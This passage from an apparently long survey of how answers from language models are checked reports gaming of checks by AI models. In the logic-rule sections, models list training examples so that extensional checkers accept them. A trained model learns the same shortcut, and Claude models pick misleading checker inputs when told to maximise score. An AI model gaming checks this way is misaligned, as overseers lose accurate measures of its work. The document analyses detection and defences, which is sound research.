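This passes because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. Each listed train is eastbound, and every other train is not. On another task, GPT-5 put a similar list inside a rule:

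`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1) ; … ; has_car(T,car10_1).`

The semicolon means "or", so the rule classifies a train as eastbound if it contains any of the named cars. Since each car belongs to only one train, naming a car identifies its train.

The plain list doesn't meet the SLR-Bench prompt's request for a rule with conditions. The second version does, and the only request it can fail is the one for the shortest rule. In a task with one eastbound train, it meets that request too, because the single condition `has_car(T,car0_1)` separates the trains, whereas the rule about red cars needs two conditions.

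Helff and colleagues suggest that the second version reflects pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the instructions require a rule, so a model that has found only a list must write it as one. The outputs alone don't show which explanation is right.

To detect both kinds of list, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, then run the model's rule again. They call this isomorphic verification because the renamed task has the same logical structure. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, while attributes such as "red" stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because train0 no longer exists. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's original answer, so it works even on closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

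*ALBI* (2026) renames the predicates, which are the words for properties and relations, and tests whether a system can still find a correct rule. This shows whether the system depends on familiar words. It wouldn't expose a system that answers with a list of objects, because the objects keep their names.

### Which models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model 250 tasks in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows how many shortcuts they found and the share of hard tasks on which the model's rule also passed the renaming test.

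| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
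| Eight models classed as non-RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 14% |

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were in the medium and hard tiers, and GPT-5 nano produced 368. Weaker models leave more tasks unsolved, but that explains only part of the difference between models. On the hard tasks it failed to solve, GPT-5 nano produced a shortcut about 76% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and less than 1% for GPT-5. More effort also made GPT-5 mini produce shortcuts more often, even though it left fewer tasks unsolved.

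The effect on a score could be large. Under an extensional check alone, GPT-5 nano would score about 77% on the hard tier, well above GPT-5's 50%, but the leaderboard in Helff and colleagues' 2025 paper gives it only 2%. Both papers report the same cost for the model and, after rounding, the same number of tokens. If they scored the same outputs, the earlier judge must have rejected the lists for a reason not explained by the 2025 paper's description of it.

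Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to RLVR-trained models. They found none in the eight models they class as non-RLVR, but they also found none in three of the eight RLVR configurations. *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a web page from the same group, AIML-TUDA, more cautiously says that some language models abandon rule-finding, which fits these results better.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, because OpenAI has not published the details. Among those models, the ones that produced shortcuts also generated more text, at least 4.9 million tokens each compared with at most 2.7 million for the others, so longer reasoning could explain the difference as well as RLVR. Length isn't enough to cause shortcuts either, since OLMo-3 32B generated 16 million tokens without one. The three Ministral models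 in the non-RLVR group wrote valid Prolog only 47% to 61% of the time, which gave them fewer chances to submit a list that worked.

The OLMo models allow a closer comparison because their training methods are published. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but more RLVR, took 13. Helff and colleagues interpret the increase as an effect of further optimisation. But accuracy on the basic tier also fell from 99% to 81%, so the extra training changed more than the use of shortcuts. All of these results come from a single kind of task, which Helff and colleagues list as a limitation.

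### Two training runs that differ only in the checker

Helff and colleagues tested the effect of the checker by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on SLR-Bench. One run rewarded rules that passed the extensional check, and the other rewarded rules that passed the renaming check. The runs were otherwise identical, and each lasted about 500 steps. The researchers tracked both scores in both runs, with a maximum score of 10.

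In the extensional run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points. In the run with the renaming reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between finished models, because only the reward differed. It shows that an extensional reward can teach a model to list examples. It also suggests that the checker matters more than RLVR in general, since the released OLMo-3 7B, which had RLVR training, produced no shortcuts. But there was only one run of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show how often the scores diverge or whether they usually do so around step 250. It also can't show where the GPT-5 models' shortcuts came from, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which checkers it used. (Training experiments with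 other faulty checkers belong to the section on strict checks.)

### A list that survives renaming

The renaming test detects dependence on names, but a model can list examples without naming them. Suppose there are four trains with one car each, and the hidden rule is again "the train has a red car".

| Train | Direction | Car |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | east | red, short, full wall |
| train1 | east | red, long, railing |
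| train2 | west | blue, short, full wall |
| train3 | west | green, long, railing |

A model could describe the two eastbound trains in full by saying that a train is eastbound if its car is either red, short and full-walled or red, long and fitted with a railing. This rule contains no names, so it passes both checks, but it still lists the eastbound trains one by one.

Five colours, two lengths and two wall types give 20 possible cars, four of them red. The next table shows how four rules for "eastbound" would label trains with each of these cars.

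| Rule | Original names | New names | All 20 possible cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is red | accept | accept | all correct |
| The train is train0 or train1 | accept | reject | misses all 4 red cars on new trains |
| The car matches one of the two full descriptions | accept | accept | misses 2 of the 4 red cars |
| The car is neither blue nor green | accept | accept | wrongly includes 8 of the other 16 |

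The last rule also passes, although it is a wrong generalisation rather than a list. Helff and colleagues say that passing the renaming test requires genuine rule induction. But the example shows that the test only rules out lists of names, and doesn't establish that the model found the right rule or any general rule.

It also limits what the second training run can show. A list of descriptions, one of the shortcuts that remain once the checker blocks names, would raise the extensional and renaming scores equally, so the gap between them would stay at zero. There is no evidence that the model learned to write such lists. For the hardest tasks, with 16 eastbound trains, five or six cars per train and about ten attributes per car, a complete list would have hundreds of conditions. But a model can often shorten the list by leaving out attributes that don't help separate the trains.

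A designer could block these lists by testing the model's rule on new trains, which the program can label using the hidden rule. This is fair only if the original examples are enough to identify the hidden rule. If a task has one red eastbound train and one blue westbound train, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit as rules for eastbound trains. They would label a new yellow train differently, and the original examples don't show which label is correct.

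Another option is to limit the length of the rule. In the hardest tier, the hidden rules have four or five conditions and there are 12 to 16 eastbound trains, so a limit slightly above the hidden rule's length would block both kinds of list. It would also enforce an instruction already in the prompt. Small tasks need a different test, because a list of one train can be as short as the true rule.

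### Renaming compared with a ban on names

A simpler way to block the lists that Helff and colleagues found would be to reject any rule that contains the name of a train or car. The checker would have to check the rule's text but would not need to run the rule twice. The prompt could also state this ban, just as the rules of the number puzzle state that each number must appear once.

The ban and the renaming test can disagree. Suppose a model writes "the train has a red car, or it is train0", and train0 has a red car. The rule passes the renaming test because its first condition is enough, but the ban rejects it. If the task asks for the shortest rule, rejecting it is probably better because the name is unnecessary.

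The ban is weaker against indirect references, because a model could write a Prolog program that builds the name "train0" from smaller pieces of text as it runs. The renaming test would catch this, because the resulting name would no longer match any train.

A model could also avoid names by referring to position, for example by collecting the trains in the order the facts list them and choosing the first and third. The ban would not rule this out. In Helff and colleagues' example of renaming, the facts keep their original order, so the shortcut would also pass the renaming test. Shuffling the facts as well as changing the names would catch it.

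The two methods work well together. The ban defines what a legal answer may contain, and renaming tests whether the rule still depends on names in a way the ban missed. However, neither would reject the list of full descriptions.

### Choosing the evidence that the checker sees

A checker can also reach the wrong verdict if a model controls which evidence the checker receives. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) studies this in equation discovery, where a program looks for the equation behind a simulated physical process. The checker fits 92 combinations of candidate terms to the data. It either identifies an equation, reports that a necessary term is missing from the candidates, or leaves the case undecided.

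The checker uses a numerical summary of the simulation. A program produces this summary by sampling the process at 7, 13 or 25 moments and combining the samples using 2 to 5 *test functions*, which are wave-like weighting patterns. The model may choose one of the 12 possible summaries but can't change the data, the library or the checker.

In one case, the library contained the right equation. With 25 samples and two test functions, the checker identified it, with a mismatch of only 0.006 between the equation and the summary. With seven samples and five test functions, the mismatch was 0.953, and the checker reported a missing term. This was a numerical error, since seven samples were too few to capture the fastest waves.

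The wrong verdict also earned the higher score, 13.77 compared with 10.87. The scoring formula gives 10 points for any definite verdict, adds a margin, and subtracts a tiny penalty for using more samples. The margin is at most 1 for identifying an equation but can reach 4 for reporting a missing term, where it is the mismatch divided by 0.2, minus 1. Any report of a missing term with a mismatch well above 0.4 therefore outscores a perfect identification.

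Always choosing the summary with the highest score led to a verdict of "missing term" in all 1,800 cases. That verdict was correct in the 300 cases where a term was missing and wrong in the other 1,500. Similarly, a model can submit "24" for every number puzzle.

Language models did this when their instructions encouraged it. Oikonomou and Raonic showed three Claude models the 12 summaries with their verdicts and scores, and asked them to choose one. In the 180 cases where the library contained the right equation, the models chose summaries with wrong verdicts 2 to 7 times when told to be accurate, and 102 to 174 times when told to maximise the score. Opus 4.8 made the most errors under the second instruction, although in separate prompts it usually ranked the seven-sample, five-function summary as the least trustworthy. The models were following an explicit instruction, so their choices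 show how harmful the score was, not a tendency to disobey. Adjusting the formula's constants reduced the errors to 13 in 180 at best.

Oikonomou and Raonic then tried accepting a verdict only if all four summaries with the same number of samples agreed. They compared this with always using the finest of the 12 summaries, which has 25 samples and five test functions. They also tested the rules on 900 cases from PDEBench, a public collection of physics simulations.

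| Cases | How the summary was chosen | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Main set | Four summaries agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |
| Main set | Finest summary | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| PDEBench | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 |
| PDEBench | Four summaries agree | 645 | 0 | 255 |
| PDEBench | Finest summary | 900 | 0 | 0 |

On the main set, 2.8% of definite verdicts were wrong with the finest summary alone, compared with 0.2% when the summaries had to agree. All three remaining errors came from summaries with seven samples. The four summaries in each group used the same seven moments, so they could all miss the same detail, which made their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements. On PDEBench, the agreement rule left 255 cases undecided, although the finest summary alone gave the correct verdict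 in all of them.

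## Agreement among sampled answers and what it shows

A language model that answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, will usually write different derivations and may reach different answers. The self-consistency method returns the most frequent answer. Researchers can measure agreement among samples without a reference answer, so they also use it as a sign that an answer is right and, when they have no stored answers, as a training reward.

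### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps.

1. The researcher shows the model a few worked examples, followed by the question.
2. The model produces *m* outputs, each with a derivation *rᵢ* and a final answer *aᵢ*.
3. A program ignores the derivations and returns the answer with the most votes:

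arg max*ₐ* Σ*ᵢ* 𝟙(*aᵢ* = *a*)

Here 𝟙(*aᵢ* = *a*) is 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise, and "arg max" picks the *a* with the largest total.

The method assumes that correct derivations agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where each question has one right answer but errors can lead to many different wrong ones. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that output gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because these probabilities were similar for nearly all outputs.

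As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each has a probability of 10%, and a large vote will almost always be right. If one wrong answer has a probability of 45%, a large vote will almost always be wrong. Single-sample accuracy is the same in both cases, so the benefit of voting depends on how the errors are distributed.

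### A vote needs an equivalence test

The condition *aᵢ* = *a* depends on an unstated choice about which answers count as the same. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2 and ten samples give 1/2 three times, 0.5 twice, 2/4 once and 1/3 four times.

| How the program groups answers | Largest group worth 1/2 | Votes for 1/3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | 3 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Equal value, with unreduced fractions kept apart | 5 | 4 | 1/2 |
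| Equal value | 6 | 4 | 1/2 |

String matching selects the wrong answer even though six of the ten samples are right. This error is worse than an ordinary false reject, which denies a model credit for one output, because splitting the votes for the correct answer replaces it with a wrong one.

A test can also group answers that should be separate. The relative tolerance in Xin's cascade treats 10,000 and 10,001 as equal, so it would add the votes for an off-by-one error to those for the right answer. It also treats 10,001 and 10,002 as equal, but not 10,000 and 10,002, so the groups depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. This problem doesn't arise when a checker compares each answer with one reference.

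Wang, Wei and colleagues limit their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They suggest it could extend to free text, given a good test of whether two texts agree or contradict each other. A language model could supply the test, but its mistakes would then affect the vote.

### Why agreement says little about the derivation

The formula contains no *rᵢ*, so a derivation affects the result only through its final answer. Ten samples from one model also share the same training, so they can agree without sound reasoning. They can repeat the same mistake, such as adding the denominators of two fractions. They can recall the same answer and attach different faulty derivations to it. They can take the same shortcut, such as submitting "24" in the number puzzle, which would make the vote unanimous.

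Sampled answers can all agree and still be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and singled out the errors that all fifteen shared. They then tested how well disagreement among samples could detect errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.88 for errors on which the samples varied and 0.46 for the unanimous ones.

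Saparov and He instead applied voting to whole derivations, using 100 of PrOntoQA's five-hop questions about fictional concepts. They sampled 40 derivations per question from text-davinci-002, translated each into logic, and grouped those with identical sequences of statements. They weighted each derivation by its average probability per token and chose the group with the largest total weight. Valid proof accuracy was 56%, compared with 54.5% without voting.

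Saparov and He report that this difference is not significant. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 56% runs from about 46% to 65%, so a moderate gain or loss is still possible. In the individual samples for questions the model got wrong, it gave the incorrect proof a higher overall probability than the correct one, so drawing more samples would not have helped.

In one question, Polly belongs to a chain of invented categories, one of which is angry. The correct derivation stops at that category. The two printed wrong derivations continue past it and then use a made-up rule, which is "Wumpuses are not angry" at the top of the hierarchy in one and "Rompuses are not angry" one level lower in the other. A vote over "True" and "False" would count these two together, while a vote over whole proofs counts them separately. However, voting over whole proofs also separates a complete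 proof from one that skips a line, so it can split the votes for a sound argument just as string matching splits votes for 1/2.

### When a model's mistakes coincide

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write long chains of thought before answering. Althoubi tested whether this reasoning mode makes errors more alike. Qwen3 models can run with the mode on or off, so he could compare a model with itself, without differences in size or training data. The full experiment also included other models. It collected eight samples per problem from each of eight model settings on 1,171 problems, for a total of 74,944.

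He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem, and *nₐ* of them are the particular answer *a*, the *collision index* is

*C* = Σ*ₐ* *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If four wrong answers are all 1/3, *C* is 1. If two are 1/3 and the others are 1/4 and 2/5, *C* is 2/12, or about 0.17. The table gives the average *C* over problems with at least two wrong answers.

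| Benchmark | 8B, mode off | 8B, mode on | 32B, mode off | 32B, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC, another mathematics competition | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond, science with four options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer errors in reasoning mode, so the two averages cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with the mode on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, with a median increase of 0.124.

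This is good evidence for these two models, although many of the individual differences are uncertain and both models belong to one family. The checker could also account for some of the effect. If it keeps rejecting a correct answer because of its form, or if the reference is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer will appear to repeat a mistake. A few such cases could matter among 25 problems. Form matters less on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the index also rose, because the checker there compares only letters.

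Althoubi also reports that the reasoning mode gave fewer distinct answers, for example 339 instead of 522 on MATH-500 with the 8B model. That is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one gave both reasoning models and other models about a quarter of the improvement available to them. Reasoning models gained less accuracy, 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, because they had less room to improve. Repeated errors make a wrong vote more likely on hard problems, but fewer problems are hard for a reasoning model. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models gave mostly wrong answers to 13.6% of problems on average, compared with 36.9% with it off.

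Giving more weight to confident samples did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five benchmarks. After he corrected for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote. For the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of a correct answer when the reasoning mode was off, but of an error when it was on.

### How often the vote is wrong

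In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models without a reasoning mode on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, sampling 64 answers per question. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. However, it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

These results are compatible because voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly 20%, 20% and 50% of the time, with its most common answer right only on the third. With many samples, voting changes these accuracies to 0%, 0% and 100%. The average rises from 30% to 33%, even though accuracy falls on two of the three questions.

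The high share of harmed questions is therefore less surprising than it sounds. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and voting counts as harmful in roughly nine-tenths of those cases because an occasional sample was right. Many of those right answers may have been guesses, since each question has only four options.

Even among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least. The highest-agreement groups were small, with 43 questions for Qwen and 21 for Llama out of the 151 that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm his hypotheses. He leaves the pattern as an open problem.

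In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition questions and took a majority vote over 16 samples. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method for choosing among them would correct fewer than half of the vote's errors.

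Ma and Zhang then collected eight further answers and replaced the vote if at least *k* of them agreed on a different answer. A replacement is a *rescue* if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a *regression* if it does the opposite. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions in *N* cases, accuracy changes by (*R* − *D*)/*N*. The results depended on where the eight answers came from:

- **More reasoning by the same model** rarely changed the vote, and never did when *k* was 7 or 8. Usually the new answers confirmed the old one. When the vote was wrong, they most often failed to agree on anything.
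- **Programs written by the model and then run** gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases at *k* = 5. At *k* = 6, there were 2.59 rescues and no regressions.
- **A more accurate model** gave 9.04 rescues per 100 cases at *k* = 5. However, the combined method did not show an advantage over using the more accurate model alone.
- **A less accurate model** caused more regressions than rescues at *k* = 5 and *k* = 6.

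Most wrong votes lacked agreement among the samples, which suggests that agreement was more informative here than in Bahuguna's experiment. The models were stronger, and wrong answers could vary more than on a test with four options. Running a program also has an advantage over drawing another sample, because the computer does the calculation. But the program can still solve the wrong problem, and Ma and Zhang did not isolate how much of the improvement came from running the code.

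### Training on the majority answer

RLVR normally needs a reference answer for each problem. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a vote among the model's own answers. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each test question 64 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Samples that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. As the model changes, new votes produce new labels.

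The choice of equivalence test matters even more here. The published pseudo-code counts identical extracted answers. Unless the extraction step also normalises them, the four samples in the earlier example that answered 1/3 would be rewarded, and the six correct samples would receive nothing.

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 5, the label is 7, and the samples are 7, 7, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 5. The two 7s wrongly receive 1 and the 5 wrongly receives 0, but the other five rewards are correct. The model's errors were widely scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

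The reward is less informative than the 92% suggests. The model was wrong about 87% of the time, so a program that gave every sample 0 would have been right equally often but taught the model nothing. On a problem with a wrong label, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and every correct answer gets 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a majority label discards all minority answers, whatever their quality.

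Even so, after training, the model's average accuracy was higher than that of the untrained model's vote over 64 samples on every benchmark in that comparison. Some of the gain may have come from better-formatted or shorter answers. For a smaller Qwen model, responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600, under a limit of 3,072. Memorization may also have contributed. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60%.

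He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what this reward does in the long run. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let *β* be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward in one round, the new probability would be

*p*′ = *p* e^(1/*β*) / (*p* e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

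With *β* = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a majority for 1/3 grows just as a majority for 1/2 would.

He et al. prove that *p* approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises in every round. The final accuracy would then equal the accuracy of the original majority vote. Zuo et al.'s model exceeded the accuracy of its original vote, so some of its majority answers must have changed during training. Learning from one problem can change the model's answer to another, and the proof does not cover this effect.

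In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 problems, rewards based on the majority vote at first worked as well as rewards based on true reference answers. Then the majority reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the scores on other benchmarks fell. He et al. also varied the training settings and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Performance eventually declined in nearly all settings, and even the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

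Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but deteriorated with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, which would explain why training on the 30 problems of one AIME can work when training on thousands fails.

They also chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these wrong answers made the model more certain of them, yet its AIME and AMC scores improved. So a higher score after training on majority answers is not evidence that those answers were right.

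Several groups have tried to make the labels more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong. This helps when the majority is weak, but not when the samples strongly agree on a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to correct popular wrong answers before rewards are assigned. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a tool gave extra weight to answers it judged correct. Only 25% to 39% of those judgments were right, but training still worked better than with a plain majority vote on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same tool's judgments to discard answers did harm. A weak outside check can therefore be useful as evidence even if it is too unreliable to decide alone.

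### Consistent steps and stable answers

"Consistency" has two other common meanings. A derivation is *internally consistent* if its steps agree with one another and with the final answer. An answer is *stable* if it stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Checking for either property can reveal faults that a vote over final answers misses.

| Fault | Vote over answers | Check of the steps | Rewording |
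|---|---|---|---|
| One sample in ten makes a slip in arithmetic | outvotes it | can find it | may not affect it |
| Every sample claims that 6/8 = 3/2 | misses it | can find it | probably misses it |
| The model recalls an answer from the exact wording | misses it | can find it if the steps don't lead to the answer | can find it |
| Every sample misreads the question, then reasons correctly | misses it | misses it if it only compares steps with one another | can find it if the new wording is clearer |

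Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question should not change which one is right, so it is a simple test of whether answers are stable. In an experiment by Ding (2026), which Althoubi summarises, shuffling the options reduced majority accuracy from 50% to 29%. Some of the original agreement evidently depended on the options' positions rather than their content, which sampling more answers with the original order would not have revealed.

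Training can also use reworded questions. Co-Reward, one of the methods that He and colleagues describe, takes one vote on the original question and another on a reworded version, then rewards an answer for matching each result. An answer popular under only one wording earns less, but a model that makes the same mistake under both wordings still earns full credit.

A stability test must change only details that should not affect the result. The renaming test for logic rules also meets this requirement, although it re-runs the model's original rule instead of asking the model for a new one.

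Researchers can also look for agreement among the steps of different derivations. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a three-stage method for this called CRAFT. They distinguish steps that are wrong in themselves from derivations that leave out necessary steps or add redundant ones.

1. The model writes five derivations. A program finds the terms that recur across their steps and removes steps with unusually few of them.
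2. A language model turns each derivation into a graph, with steps as points and logical relations as links. The program merges the five graphs and deletes links with little support.
3. The language model writes a new derivation by following the merged graph.

This can find a false step that appears in only one derivation, even if all five reach the same answer. It can also restore a step that only one derivation omitted. Ling and colleagues report better final answers and derivations on logic and mathematics benchmarks.

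Methods that compare steps across samples, such as CRAFT, assume that correct steps recur while flawed ones are specific to a sample. Wang, Wei and colleagues make the same assumption about answers. It fails in both cases when samples share an error, so a false step that appears in all five of CRAFT's derivations will look well supported. CRAFT can also remove valid but unusual work. It scores each link by averaging its weight over the five derivations, then deletes links that score below 0.3. If weights run from 0 to 1, a link that appears in only one derivation can score at most 0.2, so CRAFT will delete it even if it is sound.

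Ling and colleagues also tested whether knowing the correct answer helps a model judge reasoning steps. Four models looked for redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions, with and without the answer. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was negligible. So a correct majority answer would probably do little to help a model find faulty steps in the reasoning that led to it.

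## Proof checkers that accept any valid route

Most of the checkers described so far either ignore the derivation or rely on a fallible reader to judge it. A *proof assistant* avoids both problems. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks every inference. Most recent benchmarks of this kind use the proof assistant Lean.

### What the kernel checks

The part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid is a small program called the *kernel*. It has a fixed set of inference rules and accepts a proof only if every step follows from one of them. Take the theorem that *n*² + *n* is even for every natural number *n*. Two possible proofs are:

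- *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), and one of any two consecutive numbers is even.
- The claim holds for 0, and going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 2(*n* + 1), which is even.

Lean accepts a valid proof even if it differs from the one stored in a benchmark, because Lean's kernel never compares a proof with a reference. It rejects a proof that checks a claim for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and then assumes it for every other *n*, because no rule allows that step.

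People and models seldom write out every inference. They write *tactics*, commands that tell Lean how to build the proof, and the kernel checks the full proof. Writers can therefore skip tedious steps without hiding a gap. Bugs in Lean or the software around it can let an invalid proof through, so careful evaluators recheck each submission in a separate, trusted installation.

Proof checkers can grade problems that have no reference solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%.

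Their checker accepts any valid route to a proof, but the submitted theorem and all the definitions it depends on must be identical to a trusted copy. The proof may use only Lean's three standard *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A model can still fail if it finds a sound argument but can't write it in Lean.

Lean had already checked an AI system's solution to another Erdős problem, number 728. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. The system combined GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, and produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics.

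### A theorem that applies to nothing

The kernel guarantees that the hypotheses of a theorem imply its conclusion, but not that the hypotheses can ever be true. Consider this theorem:

Let *x* be an integer with *x* < 0 and *x* > 0. Then *x* = 7.

Lean accepts a proof of this theorem. Its two hypotheses contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same proof would also show that *x* = 8. The theorem is *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because no *x* satisfies its hypotheses.

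Contradictions in real benchmarks are harder to see. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, list a problem about a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … in which the sum of *a_d* over all divisors *d* of *n* is 2ⁿ for every positive *n*. The task is to prove that *n* divides *aₙ*. The Lean version omits the condition that *n* is positive, so its hypothesis also covers *n* = 0. Lean's mathematical library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, which makes the sum 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, so a model can prove the theorem without any number theory.

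CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, had a similar fault involving zero. One problem concerns an endless word that repeats every *N* letters and has no shorter period. An early Lean version assumed that no number below *N*, including 0, was a period. But shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy that assumption. The CombiBench team has since corrected the problem.

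### One expression in two number systems

Changing the number system can also alter what a theorem means. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so a subtraction that would go below zero, such as 2 − 3, gives zero instead. The table shows the effect on *b*² − 4*b* + 5.

| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Value in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

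Suppose the task is to prove that *b*² − 4*b* + 5 is at least 1 for every positive whole number *b*. In the integers, a solver can rewrite the expression as (*b* − 2)² + 1. In the natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, *b*² − 4*b* can't be negative, so the whole expression is at least 5. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, although it avoids the algebra the task was meant to test.

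The same change can make a true statement false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list a problem from the FormalMath benchmark that asks for a proof that every number of the form *a*² + 1 can be written as *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. This is true in the integers, since *b* = *a* + 2 always works. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where *a* = 1 gives 2 but no value of *b* gives 2, so no model can prove the theorem.

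### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues divide formal benchmarking into five stages. Someone chooses an informal problem, someone translates it into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and an evaluation program turns the verdicts into a score. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth stage, checking the proof.

To look for faults in the translations, they wrote programs that search Lean statements for contradictory hypotheses, counterexamples, added axioms and risky arithmetic. They ran these programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks.

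| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Mechanically proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
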